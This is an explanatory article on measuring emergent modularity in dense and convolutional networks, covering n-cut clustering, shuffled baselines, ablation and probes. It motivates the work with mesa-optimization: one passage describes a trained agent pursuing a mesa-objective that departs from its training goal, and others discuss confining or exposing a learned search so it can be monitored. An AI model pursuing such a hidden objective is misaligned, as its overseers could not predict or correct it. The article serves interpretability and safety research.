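# Measuring emergent modularity inside trained dense neural networks

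## What counts as a module, and why it matters for learned search

Emergent modularity is the division of a neural network into parts with distinct jobs, when that division arises in training rather than by design. Researchers measure it partly to make networks easier to understand. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) explains that someone analysing a modular system can inspect each module separately and then combine the findings into an account of the whole. Researchers also measure modularity for safety reasons, because some trained networks may contain a process that compares possible plans and picks one, and it would help to know where in the network that process is and what criterion it uses.

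### Neurons, weights and dense layers

A neural network is a function made of many units called neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds the results and a constant called a bias, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. One common choice, the ReLU, replaces negative sums with zero. In symbols, neuron j outputs h_j = f(Σ_i w_ij x_i + b_j), and this output is called its activation. Activations vary with the input, while the weights stay fixed once training ends. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them in small steps, usually by gradient descent, to lower the error on a set of examples, without anyone assigning tasks to particular neurons.

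In a dense network, every neuron in one layer has a weighted connection to every neuron in the next. In *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026) trained a dense network with three hidden layers of 300 neurons each on five arithmetic rules at once, including a + b, ab and a². 90,000 weights connect each pair of neighbouring hidden layers, and any of those weights may end up serving any of the rules. Any division of labour in a dense network has to come from training, whereas the designers of a mixture-of-experts network settle part of it in advance by building separate blocks and a router that sends each input to some of them.

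### Connection and function

"Modular" has two senses. A network is structurally modular to the degree that its neurons fall into groups with strong connections inside and weak ones between. Filan and colleagues treat neurons as points in a graph and use the absolute size of each weight as the strength of the connection between two points. They score a division into groups by how much connection weight leaves each group (the normalized cut, or n-cut). This score depends only on the weights, so computing it doesn't require running the network.

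Functional modularity concerns which part of a network does what. In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, Béna and Goodman (2025) draw their criteria for it from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. A functional module carries out one piece of a larger function, responds only to certain kinds of input, can fail without making its neighbours fail, and has restricted access to information outside itself. A module in the full sense needs both a boundary and an identifiable job, so strong connections alone are enough for a cluster but not for a full module.

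A cluster may have no single job. Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, built a network in two halves of 100 neurons, each of which received its own handwritten digit. The network had to name the first digit if both were odd or both even, and the second digit otherwise. Each half could therefore recognise its own digit and send the other a single bit, odd or even. They varied p, the fraction of possible connections between the halves that existed, which determines the standard index of structural modularity, Q = (1 − p)/(2(1 + p)), with a maximum of 0.5. They then measured how much better each half handled its own digit than the other one. Even at Q = 0.35, which is high on this scale, the halves could show little or no specialization. On two of three measures, specialization began to rise only above Q = 0.49, when fewer than one in a hundred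 of the possible cross-connections remained.

In the 2025 experiments, which used 25 neurons per half, the halves specialized only weakly even when Q was above 0.4. Béna and Goodman also found that the halves specialized more when the two digits varied independently and when neurons or connections were scarce. These experiments don't show how often large networks behave this way, but one toy network is enough to show that what each part of a network does can't be inferred from its connections alone.

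Conversely, a job can be spread over neurons that form no cluster. Suppose one task requires a quantity a and another requires b, and that one neuron outputs a + b while a second outputs a − b. Deleting either neuron ruins both tasks. Yet the sum of the two outputs depends only on a and their difference only on b, so the jobs are perfectly separable along directions that mix the neurons.

Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, found something close to this in recurrent networks (networks that feed their activations back into themselves over time) trained on 11 simple cognitive tasks. They looked for a double dissociation, a neuroscience test in which removing one part harms task A but spares task B, and removing another part does the opposite. For two unrelated tasks in a network with the tanh nonlinearity, the score was 0.00 when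 they removed sets of neurons, 0.37 after a rotation of the activation space, and 0.47 after a more flexible linear map. With the softplus nonlinearity, removing sets of neurons was enough to score 0.59. Saha and colleagues optimized the rotation for two tasks they had specified beforehand, which limits its use for discovering unknown parts.

### Learned search and mesa-optimizers

Search is a way of computing an answer by generating candidate actions or plans, scoring them by some criterion, and keeping a good one. Programmers wrote this procedure into many chess programs. In learned search, training produces the same kind of process.

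Much of the vocabulary for learned search comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through a space of possibilities for those that score high on an objective the system explicitly represents. Because the definition depends on how a system works, a bottle cap is not an optimizer. It keeps water in a bottle, but the search was done by the person who designed it. Gradient descent is an optimizer because it searches among possible weights. The paper calls it the base optimizer and its target the base objective. If the trained network also runs a search towards an objective, it is a mesa-optimizer (from a Greek word for "below"), and its target is the mesa-objective. An observer who sees only the network's actions can infer at most a behavioural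 objective, the goal that the actions appear to serve.

Training does not guarantee that the base objective and the mesa-objective agree. If an agent is trained in mazes where every door is red, "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward throughout training. If it is later placed in a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, the agent may navigate competently to the wrong thing.

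Why would training produce search at all? Hubinger and colleagues offer a small calculation. Measure optimization power in bits, where one bit halves the set of remaining policies. Let the base optimizer have P bits to spend, and let the environment contain N kinds of situation that each need their own policy. Producing a network able to do x bits of search while running costs f(x) bits. Whatever is left over goes into ready-made habits, which have to cover all N situations, so each situation benefits from

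(P − f(x))/N + x.

If f is smooth and rises ever more steeply, this total peaks where f′(x) = N, unless the training budget runs out first. Each further bit of run-time search raises the total until adding it takes N bits of training, so more varied environments favour more search. A bias towards short programs also favours search, because a general maze-solver has a shorter description than a list of every turn in a long maze. A penalty on running time discourages it. Hubinger and colleagues call the calculation a toy model with questionable assumptions. They also grant that no general and precise definition of "optimizer" exists, which makes it hard to say whether a given network is one.

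"Risks from Learned Optimization" uses "mesa-optimizer" to mean a whole network that runs a search algorithm, not a subsystem or a small agent inside it. The theory does not require the search to occupy a separate part of the network, so it could run through the same weights that recognise walls and doors.

### To confine and to expose

Confining a learned search means keeping it inside a known part of the network that has only a narrow connection to the rest. If that worked, developers could monitor or restrict the connection without understanding everything behind it. The requirements are demanding, since the search must not also run elsewhere in the network and little information can cross the connection. The two-digit network is discouraging because its task required only one bit of communication between the halves, yet they became entangled as soon as they had a moderately wide channel.

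Exposing a learned search means making the search and its objective findable and readable, so that an investigator could learn that the network is comparing plans and what criterion it uses. *searching for searching for search*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, argues that finding the search process lets you determine which goal motivates it. Its author drafted most of the post in 2022 and has since come to think the idea may not be worth pursuing.

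Either hope can be fulfilled without the other. Researchers might read a plan from activations spread across the entire network, which would reveal the search but not isolate it. They might also trace the search to one small block without being able to tell what its goal is.

### Superposition, ablation and probes

Superposition complicates both hopes. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has neurons, so each neuron helps represent several. A feature here is a property of the input, such as "contains a dog's snout", that the network represents as a direction in the space of activations. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated the effect with five features and only two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the trained network represented only the two most important, at right angles. When each feature was absent 90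 percent of the time, it represented all five, as the corners of a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions in this pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature with value 1 also registers as cos 72° ≈ 0.31 along its neighbour's direction. This interference does little harm if the features rarely occur together, and a nonlinearity can filter some of it out.

Removing a neuron from such a network damages several unrelated features. But mixed neurons do not prove superposition. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, point out that rotating perpendicular directions away from the neurons mixes the neurons just as well, as in the a + b, a − b example.

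Ablation, the standard way to test what a part is for, means removing the part and seeing what fails. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of interpretability methods, distinguishes setting activations to zero from replacing them with their average over many inputs, and warns that zeroing can cause disruptions that never occur when the network runs normally. A third variant, resampling, replaces an activation with its value from another input.

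The rest of the network may also mask the damage. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) describes how other components make up for a missing one, so the change in output can be an inaccurate measure of what the missing component did. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that this compensation is already present before any component is removed. In four language models judging statements true or false, they varied the strength λ of the signal in the one or two neurons that carried most of the verdict, from 1 (intact) through 0 (gone) to −1 (reversed). The contribution of a later component r followed a straight line, E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ, with a slope reliably different from zero in 68 of 81 cases. In 52 of them the slope was negative, so the component's support for the verdict grew as the main signal faded. The one or two core neurons accounted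 for only 53 to 57 percent of the effect, which suggests that a part that clearly does a job may do little more than half of it.

The complementary experiment keeps a part and silences everything else. In the five-rule network, Shi and colleagues scored each weight by silencing it alone, then kept only the highest-scoring quarter of the weights for a given rule. After ordinary training, these subnetworks were large and diffuse and only partly preserved their rules. Training with a penalty that pushes weights to zero gave much smaller subnetworks that performed almost as well as the full network.

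A linear probe is a linear classifier trained to predict a concept from a network's activations, without changing the network. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) showed that a probe can score well by memorising words. Their probe identified parts of speech from a language model's activations with 97.2 percent accuracy, but the same kind of probe still reached 71.2 percent when they gave every word an arbitrary label. Even when a probe succeeds without memorising, it shows only that the information is available, not that the network uses it. A low score doesn't show that the information is absent, because it may be present in a form that a linear probe recovers poorly (*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, 2026).

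All of these measurements need a baseline, the score that the same method gives where the structure of interest is absent. Any unevenness in the weights can produce clusters, so Filan and colleagues compare each trained network with copies whose weights they shuffled within each layer. In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021), Hod, Filan and colleagues compare each cluster with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer. Untrained networks are also a useful control because, as Béna and Goodman note, a search over subsets of weights can find a working subnetwork even in a random network, though the subnetworks they found in trained networks performed substantially better.

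### Four questions for every case

Hod and colleagues describe an ideal modular network in which every sub-task is necessary, a single group of neurons performs it, and that group performs nothing else. Real networks fall short of this ideal in different ways, and for safety we also need to be able to find the modules. We can therefore ask four questions about any supposed module.

1. Is the part separable? Its connections to the rest should be weaker than a shuffled or random baseline would give, or its removal should leave other functions standing.
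2. Does it do one job? The halves of the two-digit network fail here despite their clear boundary.
3. Does it contain all of that job? Confinement depends on this more than on anything else, since a search that also runs outside the part is not confined. The true-or-false neurons would fail.
4. Would someone find it who did not know what to look for? Probes, and rotations fitted to named tasks, presuppose that the investigator can already name the concept. A learned search may offer no such handle. The essay *Searching for Search* suggests that a network would store its candidate plans in compressed form, and that the more it compresses them, the harder they become to tell from noise.

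## Clustering the weights of image classifiers

Researchers can look for separable parts in a network's weights without deciding beforehand what the parts might do. In an early attempt, *Modular Representation of Layered Neural Networks*, Watanabe, Hiramatsu and Kashino (2017) counted a connection as present if its absolute weight exceeded a threshold, then grouped neurons of the same layer that had similar connections to the layers before and after. To test the method, they generated data from three independent networks, each with 15 neurons per layer, trained one network with 45 neurons per layer on the merged data, and recovered the three parts. The method still worked almost perfectly when they added up to seven random links between the source networks, but not with eight or more.

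Across 300 training runs on data of this kind, networks with clearer groups usually had lower error on new examples, with correlations as strong as −0.61. For networks trained on statistics about Japanese municipalities, the correlation was only −0.03. Watanabe and colleagues had no measure of how clear the groups would look by chance, and they noted that network analysis still lacked a suitable statistical test.

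*Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) divided plain dense networks into four clusters and called each cluster a module, regardless of its function. As a baseline, it randomly shuffled each network's own weights. The 2021 paper by Filan and colleagues superseded it. The later paper uses the term "clusterability" instead, divides networks into 12 clusters, and adds convolutional networks.

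### From weights to a graph

Filan and colleagues build a graph from a trained network, with the input pixels, hidden neurons and outputs as vertices. An edge joins each pair of neurons in neighbouring layers, and its weight, A_ij, is the absolute value of the weight connecting them in the network. They leave out the biases and any neuron that has lost all its connections.

A convolutional network slides small filters across an image. A channel, the map of responses that one filter produces, plays the role of a neuron. Each channel in one layer influences each channel in the next through a small grid of weights, often 3 by 3, called a kernel slice. The weight of the edge between two channels is the L1 norm of this slice, the sum of its entries' absolute values. A slice containing 0.5, −0.2, 0.1 and six zeros gives an edge of weight 0.8. For these networks, the graph includes only the hidden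 convolutional layers.

Three quantities are needed to score a division of the graph.

- The degree of a neuron is the total weight of its edges, d_i = Σ_j A_ij.
- The volume of a group X is the sum of its neurons' degrees, vol(X) = Σ_{i in X} d_i. An edge inside the group counts twice, once for each end.
- W(X, X̄) is the total weight of the edges that lead from X to the rest of the network.

The normalized cut of a division into k clusters is then

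n-cut(X₁, …, X_k) = Σ_i W(X_i, X̄_i) / vol(X_i).

Dividing by the volume discourages splits that isolate a single neuron. *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering* (von Luxburg, 2007) explains that minimizing the cut weight alone often separates one vertex from the rest. With the division, a lone neuron adds a full 1 to the score, because all of its weight leaves its group.

Dividing the n-cut by k gives the average share of a cluster's connection weight that leaves the cluster. Filan and colleagues describe this as a probability. If we pick a cluster at random, then pick one of the edge ends attached to its neurons with probability proportional to edge weight, n-cut/k is the chance that the edge leads out of the cluster.

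An n-cut of 0 means that the clusters are completely disconnected. *Unifying equivalences across unsupervised learning, network science, and imaging/network neuroscience* (2025) shows that minimizing the n-cut amounts to maximizing a variant of the modularity index Q that divides by each cluster's volume. This variant is zero when the weight between neurons is distributed in proportion to their degrees, and its formula then gives an n-cut of k − 1, where k is the number of clusters. With 12 clusters, an n-cut of 11 therefore indicates no group structure.

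### Why the search needs a shortcut

The main experiments use dense networks with 784 input pixels, four hidden layers of 256 neurons and 10 outputs, for a total of 1,818 neurons. There are too many ways to divide these neurons into 12 groups to try them all. Finding the division with the lowest n-cut is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. Spectral clustering solves an easier problem instead.

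The case of two clusters shows how. Give each neuron i a number f_i, with one positive value for everyone in the first cluster and one negative value for everyone in the second. von Luxburg shows that, for suitably chosen values, the n-cut is proportional to

fᵀLf = ½ Σ_{i,j} A_ij (f_i − f_j)².

Here L = D − A is the graph Laplacian, A is the matrix of edge weights, and D is a matrix with the degrees on its diagonal. The sum is small when strongly connected neurons are assigned the same number.

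The problem is hard because each f_i can take only two values, which leaves a vast number of combinations to choose from. The relaxed problem lets each f_i be any real number, but still rules out the useless solution in which every neuron gets the same number. Its solution is the eigenvector of the normalized Laplacian, L_norm = D⁻¹L, with the second-smallest eigenvalue. An eigenvector is a vector that a matrix stretches without turning, and its eigenvalue is the stretching factor. Standard software can compute this eigenvector quickly. For k clusters, the full procedure is as follows.

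1. Compute L_norm from the edge weights.
2. Find the k eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues.
3. Give each neuron k coordinates, namely its entries in those k eigenvectors.
4. Group the neurons with k-means. This algorithm places k centres, assigns each point to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats.
5. Calculate the n-cut of the resulting clusters.

The spectral shortcut is not guaranteed to find the best division. For a closely related score, von Luxburg describes ladder-shaped graphs with 4m vertices in which the best division cuts two edges but the spectral method cuts m. Filan and colleagues therefore report the n-cut of the division that the algorithm found for a network, and a better division may exist. They run the same algorithm on the shuffled copies, so the comparison is fair unless the algorithm performs worse on one kind of graph than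 on the other.

### A network of four neurons

Suppose a network has two inputs, a and b, and two hidden neurons, c and d. After training, the edges a–c and b–d have weight 4, while a–d and b–c have weight 1. Every neuron has degree 5. The cluster {a, c} has volume 10, and edges of total weight 2 leave it. The same holds for {b, d}, so the n-cut is 2/10 + 2/10 = 0.4, and an average of 20 percent of the weight leaves each cluster.

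The normalized Laplacian of this graph has eigenvalues 0, 0.4, 1.6 and 2. The eigenvector for 0.4 is 1 at a and c and −1 at b and d, so k-means finds the two clusters. In this case the relaxed problem has the same answer as the original one, and the eigenvalue equals the n-cut.

Rearranging the same four weights so that both 4s are on a's edges changes the degrees of a, b, c and d to 8, 2, 5 and 5. The clusters {a, c} and {b, d} then have volumes 13 and 7, and the edges between them have a total weight of 5, so the score is 5/13 + 5/7 ≈ 1.10. No other division scores lower. The second eigenvalue is now exactly 1, so the minimum of the relaxed problem is lower than the score of any actual division.

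There are six ways to place two 4s and two 1s on four edges. Two of them, with the 4s on a–c and b–d or on a–d and b–c, score 0.4. The other four score about 1.10. A random rearrangement would therefore match the trained network's score one time in three, so in a graph this small the clusters are no evidence that training arranged the weights.

### Shuffled copies and effect sizes

Chance matches are much rarer with thousands of weights. Filan and colleagues make 50 shuffled copies of each trained dense network and cluster them in the same way. For convolutional networks, they shuffle the edge weights between channels. They estimate a p-value, the probability that a shuffled copy would score as low as the trained network. With 50 shuffles, the smallest possible estimate is 1/51, just under 0.02, which occurs when the trained network scores lower than all its copies. They also compute a Z-score,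 the difference between the trained network's score and the copies' mean score, divided by the standard deviation of the copies' scores.

A network has absolute clusterability if its n-cut is low, and relative clusterability if its n-cut is lower than those of its shuffled copies. Both measures are necessary, because the absolute score can mislead when a network is pruned, meaning that small weights are set to zero during training. In networks trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, pruning 90 percent of the weights lowered the average n-cut from 10.02 to 8.88, but the average for the shuffled copies also fell, from 10.17 to 9.18. Most of the improvement came from having fewer connections, regardless of where those connections were.

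Relative clusterability can also mislead, because a tiny difference may be statistically significant. In one experiment, Filan and colleagues divided ten pruned MNIST networks into 10 clusters each, and every network had a lower n-cut than all 320 of its shuffled copies. The average n-cut was 7.14, so about 71 percent of the weight attached to an average cluster led out of it, compared with 74 percent in the shuffled copies. Networks trained with dropout, which turns off randomly chosen neurons at each training step, were more clusterable, at 67 percent compared with 74 percent in their shuffled copies.

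These clusters are statistically significant but not well separated. Most of a cluster's connection weight is on links to neurons outside it, so anyone trying to confine a process to one cluster would have to monitor those links.

### Plain dense networks

In the main experiments, Filan and colleagues trained five dense networks in each condition, on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing pictures. They measured each network just before pruning and again at the end. Some networks were trained with dropout, and others with a penalty on the absolute values of the weights (L1 regularization) or on their squares (L2 regularization). Accuracy on new images was about 98 percent for MNIST and 87 to 89 percent for Fashion-MNIST in every condition. The table gives the MNIST averages for 12 clusters.

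| Training | Pruned | n-cut | n-cut of shuffled copies | Weight leaving a cluster (trained / shuffled) | Networks below all 50 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regularization | no | 10.02 | 10.17 | 84% / 85% | 5 of 5 |
| Dropout | no | 9.97 | 10.30 | 83% / 86% | 5 of 5 |
| L1 | no | 9.06 | 6.50 | 76% / 54% | 0 of 5 |
| L2 | no | 9.64 | 9.39 | 80% / 78% | 1 of 5 |
| No regularization | yes | 8.88 | 9.18 | 74% / 77% | 5 of 5 |
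| Dropout | yes | 8.35 | 9.25 | 70% / 77% | 5 of 5 |
| L1 | yes | 10.06 | 2.72 | 84% / 23% | 0 of 5 |
| L2 | yes | 8.34 | 8.60 | 69% / 72% | 3 of 5 |

Networks trained on Fashion-MNIST showed nearly the same pattern. Before training, networks of this shape had n-cuts between 10.2 and 10.4. After training, the average n-cut was lower in every condition, though the pruned L1 networks stayed closest to the starting range.

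Dropout had the clearest effect. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* points out that one might expect the opposite, since dropout encourages neurons to spread their weight over many inputs instead of relying on a few.

The L1 networks gave the strangest results. Before pruning, they had the lowest n-cut in the upper half of the table, but their shuffled copies scored far lower still. A plausible explanation is that L1 regularization leaves only a few weights that aren't close to zero. When shuffling scatters those weights at random, they form small, isolated groups that are easy to separate. A working network can't have many such groups, because its remaining weights have to carry information from the pixels to the answer.

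Pruning determines which connections survive, so the clusters might come from the pattern of surviving connections alone. Filan and colleagues tested this by shuffling only the non-zero weights. The resulting networks had lower n-cuts than fully shuffled ones, so the pattern does contribute. The trained networks had even lower n-cuts, so the sizes of the surviving weights also matter.

The 2020 experiments included a harder task, classifying shrunken, grey versions of the small photographs in CIFAR-10 into ten classes. Without dropout, only one of ten pruned networks scored lower than all 320 of its shuffled copies, and five scored higher than all of theirs. With dropout, nine of ten scored lower than all of their copies. These networks classified only about 42 percent of new images correctly, so the results may not hold for networks that have mastered their task. The 2020 paper described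 its trained networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense", and the later results for plain dense networks do not change that assessment.

### Convolutional networks

The results for dense networks held only partly for convolutional ones. Filan and colleagues trained small convolutional networks, with three layers of 64 channels, on the same two datasets. Before training, their n-cuts were between 10.90 and 10.95, close to the 11 that indicates no group structure. Without pruning, only 3 of the 20 networks trained with dropout or no regularization scored lower than all their copies. All ten networks trained with L2 regularization did so by a wide margin. On MNIST, 67 percent of the weight left an average cluster in these networks, compared with 85 percent in their copies.

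Even this disappeared after pruning. None of the 40 pruned networks had a lower n-cut than all of its copies, and the networks' average n-cut was higher than the copies' in every condition.

For a larger test, Filan and colleagues trained VGG networks, a widely used convolutional design, on CIFAR-10. Low scores were common only when dropout was combined with pruning. Of the ten pruned networks with dropout, half of which also had L2 regularization, nine scored lower than all their copies. In the pruned networks with dropout but no L2 regularization, on average 53 percent of a cluster's weight led outside it, against 66 percent in the copies, one of the larger gaps in the study. Only one of the other 40 VGG networks scored lower than all its copies. Dropout is standard for such networks, as they note, but pruning is not.

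They also downloaded six networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Clustering was less stable in networks of this size, so they ran k-means from 100 random starting points instead of 10 and used 100 shuffled copies.

| Network | n-cut | n-cut of shuffled copies (± standard deviation) | Weight leaving a cluster (trained / shuffled) |
|---|---|---|---|
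| VGG-16 | 7.800 | 8.213 ± 0.019 | 65.0% / 68.4% |
| VGG-19 | 7.330 | 7.655 ± 0.043 | 61.1% / 63.8% |
| ResNet-18 | 7.90 | 8.51 ± 0.28 | 65.8% / 70.9% |
| ResNet-34 | 6.318 | 6.375 ± 0.001 | 52.7% / 53.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 4.125 | 4.185 ± 0.001 | 34.4% / 34.9% |
| Inception-V3 | 2.906 | 2.938 ± 0.007 | 24.2% / 24.5% |

All six p-values were 0.01 or 0.02, but the sizes of the differences vary widely. ResNet-34's n-cut is dozens of standard deviations below those of its copies, although it is less than 1 percent lower. ResNet-18's is 7 percent lower, but that is only about two standard deviations. A Z-score mainly measures how sure we can be that there is a difference, and is a poor guide to how separate the clusters are.

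Inception-V3 has by far the lowest n-cut: in an average cluster, a quarter of the connection weight leads to other clusters. Filan and colleagues attribute this to its architecture, which its designers made modular. The shuffled copies keep that architecture and have almost as low an n-cut, so training seems to have added very little modularity.

### Do divisible tasks give more clusters?

Filan and colleagues suspected that clusters form when different parts of a network compute different things independently. To test this, they squeezed two pictures side by side into one image. In the "same" version, both pictures belonged to the same class, which the network had to identify. In the "diff" version, the network had to add the two class numbers and give the last digit of the sum. A network would benefit from recognizing the two pictures separately before combining the results.

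All 20 "diff" networks had a lower n-cut than every one of their shuffled copies, as did 13 of the 20 "same" networks. On MNIST with pruning, the average gap between trained and shuffled networks was 0.72 for "diff" and 0.11 for "same". On Fashion-MNIST the gaps were similar, at 0.41 for "diff" and 0.35 for "same", and the "diff" networks had the higher absolute n-cut.

A version for convolutional networks, which stacked the two pictures in separate input channels, gave weaker results. Four of ten unpruned "diff" networks scored lower than all their copies, while none of the "same" networks did. After pruning, no network of either type did.

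Another experiment tested a related idea, that separate regions of a network handle separate kinds of input. Filan and colleagues mixed MNIST digits with pictures of vertical lines, which the network had to count. If each kind of picture got its own region, training on the mixture should give a lower n-cut than training on either kind alone. In pruned networks without dropout, the n-cut was 8.88 for digits alone and 7.36 for lines alone, and the mixtures fell in between, at 7.96 and 8.26. This counts against the idea but doesn't refute it, because the lines are an artificial task.

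The result was stronger for networks trained on arithmetic. These networks received two numbers, x and y, and had to output 512 polynomials at once, each a sum of some of the nine terms from 1 to x²y². Every term other than the constant appears in 256 of the polynomials, so an efficient network would compute each term once and reuse it. The pruned networks without regularization had an average n-cut of 8.01, against 9.30 for their copies, and all five scored lower than every copy. This fits the hypothesis, though it doesn't show that any cluster computes a particular term.

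In their most informative experiments, Filan and colleagues trained networks on 60,000 images of pure noise with random labels. The networks never did better than guessing. Their n-cuts stayed at the level of untrained networks before pruning and matched those of their shuffled copies after it (9.34 against 9.33). Training for 1,000 rounds instead of 20 made no difference. These results suggest that gradient descent alone doesn't produce clusters.

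When trained on only 3,000 noise images, networks without dropout memorized every label. All ten networks scored lower than all their copies, averaging 8.75 against 9.15. That gap is somewhat wider than the one for ordinary MNIST digits, although these networks trained for five times as long. Filan and colleagues conclude that clusters are a by-product of learning or memorization.

The memorization result also weakens the case for treating clusters as modules. The weights formed clusters about as distinct as those of a digit classifier, even though noise contains no strokes, shapes or common sub-tasks for part of the network to specialize in.

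In the doctoral thesis *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*, Filan (2024) later described the evidence on datasets as "ambiguous results that are not predicted by any simple theory".

### What the n-cut leaves out

The findings held up with 4, 7 and 10 clusters, but with 2 clusters none of 40 pruned networks scored lower than all its shuffled copies. This may be because the two clusters were little more than early layers and late layers. Shuffling within layers doesn't change the total weight between two neighbouring layers, so a cut between them scores exactly the same in a trained network and in its copies. If weights had the same average size in every layer, cutting a network of this shape between the first and second hidden layers would give an n-cut of about 0.34. Filan and colleagues measured between 0.31 and 0.33.

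Researchers can also estimate the number of clusters from the network itself. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) uses the largest gap between neighbouring eigenvalues of the same kind of normalized Laplacian. A network with four separate pathways should have four eigenvalues near 0 and the rest near 1.

L2 regularization sometimes produced n-cuts close to zero because small groups of neurons had become almost disconnected from the rest of the network. Neither such a group nor the much larger remainder adds much to the n-cut, so the total is tiny, as it would be for a perfectly modular network, even if the remainder is not modular at all. Filan and colleagues discarded these networks and retrained until the n-cut was clearly above zero. This was reasonable, but it means they selected the L2 results partly by their outcome.

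The shuffled baseline also doesn't control for the degree of each neuron, since shuffling preserves only the set of weights in each layer. If training concentrates weight on some neurons, such as the inputs for pixels in the middle of the image, a difference from the shuffled copies could be partly due to that unevenness rather than grouping.

The graph's edges are the absolute values of the weights, so it leaves out their signs. The earlier pair of neurons that output a + b and a − b therefore has the same graph as two neurons that both output a + b, although a and b can be recovered only from the first pair. The graph also leaves out the data. The corner pixels of MNIST images are always black, so their weights never affect the network's output, but any that survive pruning still count towards the n-cut.

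Two networks that compute the same function can have different n-cuts. In a ReLU network, multiplying a hidden neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves every output unchanged but changes the graph. Filan discusses this when describing a training penalty meant to make networks more clusterable, because training could have lowered the n-cut by rescaling alone. To prevent that, the training procedure rescaled each hidden neuron's incoming weights to a fixed overall size after every step. The main measurements on plain dense networks did not include this correction.

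Apart from the polynomial task, all of this evidence comes from image classifiers. In the thesis, Filan says the method does not transfer easily to transformers, the architecture of most large language models. It isn't obvious how to turn an attention layer, which moves information between words, into a weighted graph. It also isn't obvious how to represent a calculation that runs over many words without copying the same layer for each one. Neurons may also be the wrong vertices. Filan suggests building the graph from directions in activation space instead, such as those found by sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to express activations as combinations of a few features.

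In the thesis, Filan wrote that perhaps the most obvious next step was to better understand what the clusters are for. Filan had evidence by then that they play some functional role, but described that role as still unclear.

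## Testing whether weight clusters do one job

Hod and colleagues tested whether each cluster of this kind in image classifiers has its own job. Inspecting every cluster by eye would be impractical in a large network, so they used two automatic proxies, importance and coherence.

Importance and coherence both follow from the ideal modular network described earlier, in which each necessary sub-task has its own group of neurons. A group is important to the extent that removing it lowers accuracy, which should happen in the ideal network because every sub-task is necessary. Since each group has only one sub-task, its neurons should also respond to the same features of the input, and a group is coherent to the extent that its neurons do. An ideal module would score high on both measures, but other kinds of group can too.

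### Comparing clusters with random groups

The procedure has four steps.

1. Build a graph of the network, either from its weights or from its activations. In an activation graph, the strength of the edge between two neurons is their squared Spearman correlation over a set of images. Spearman correlation compares ranks, so it detects any steadily rising or falling relationship. Squaring it means that two neurons that always move in opposite directions count as strongly connected.
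2. Divide the graph by spectral clustering, either across the whole network at once or layer by layer. Hod and colleagues used 16 clusters for small and medium networks and 32 for those trained on ImageNet.
3. Split each cluster by layer, because layers at different depths tend to represent different things. Leave out pieces that contain one neuron or an entire layer.
4. Compare each remaining piece with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer.

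To measure importance, the researchers set all weights into and out of a piece to zero and recorded the drop in accuracy on test images. One of their three measures of coherence was the class range, which is the difference between the largest and smallest accuracy drops across classes. A cluster that served only to recognize dogs would have a wide range, because removing it would greatly reduce accuracy on dogs but not on other classes, such as ships.

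The other two use feature visualization, which adjusts the pixels of an image until it excites a chosen group of neurons as strongly as possible. The visualization score is the total size of the group's activations on the finished image. A high score means one image can excite the whole group, which suggests that its neurons detect related features. Hod and colleagues also fed this image to the network and measured the entropy of the predicted class probabilities. Low entropy means the network assigns most of the probability to one class.

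### The Fisher statistic and the effect measure

Each cluster gets a rank r among 20 groups, itself and its 19 random counterparts, with 1 for the most important or coherent. The rank becomes a percentile, p = (r − 0.5)/20, and the Fisher statistic is the average of −ln p over all n clusters:

F = −(1/n) Σ_i ln p_i.

If clusters were no different from random groups, every rank would be equally likely and F would average 0.98. A cluster in first place contributes 3.69 and one in last place contributes 0.03, so a high F mainly means that unusually many clusters rank near the top.

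The effect measure describes the typical cluster. If x is a cluster's score and μ is the mean score of its random counterparts, the effect measure is the average of 2x/(x + μ) across clusters. It lies between 0 and 2, and equals 1 when clusters and random groups score the same.

The Fisher statistic and the effect measure can disagree. Suppose a network has 100 clusters, and removing a random group lowers accuracy by 2 points on average. Removing any one of thirty clusters lowers it by 6 points, and these clusters rank first. Removing any one of the other seventy lowers it by 1 point, and these rank 15th. The Fisher statistic is 0.3 × 3.69 + 0.7 × 0.32 = 1.33, which would occur by chance about once in a thousand times. The effect measure is 0.3 × 1.5 + 0.7 × 0.67 = 0.92, so the typical cluster seems less important than a random group. Yet removing a cluster lowers accuracy by 2.5 points on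 average, more than removing a random group does. The effect measure doesn't reflect this because each cluster's score is capped at 2, however much damage its removal does.

### Results by architecture

The table shows the lowest and highest values across the four ways of clustering each network. Hod and colleagues trained five networks for each of the first three rows and downloaded the networks for the other rows. For importance and the visualization score, an effect measure above 1 favours the clusters.

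| Network | Importance: Fisher | Importance: effect | Visualization score: Fisher | Visualization score: effect | Class range: Fisher | Output entropy: Fisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, MNIST | 1.46–2.13 | 0.88–1.12 | 1.21–1.36 | 1.00–1.03 | 0.91–1.03 | 0.92–1.23 |
| Small convolutional, MNIST | 1.10–1.73 | 0.81–1.08 | 1.02–1.10 | 0.93–1.00 | 0.70–0.94 | 0.90–0.99 |
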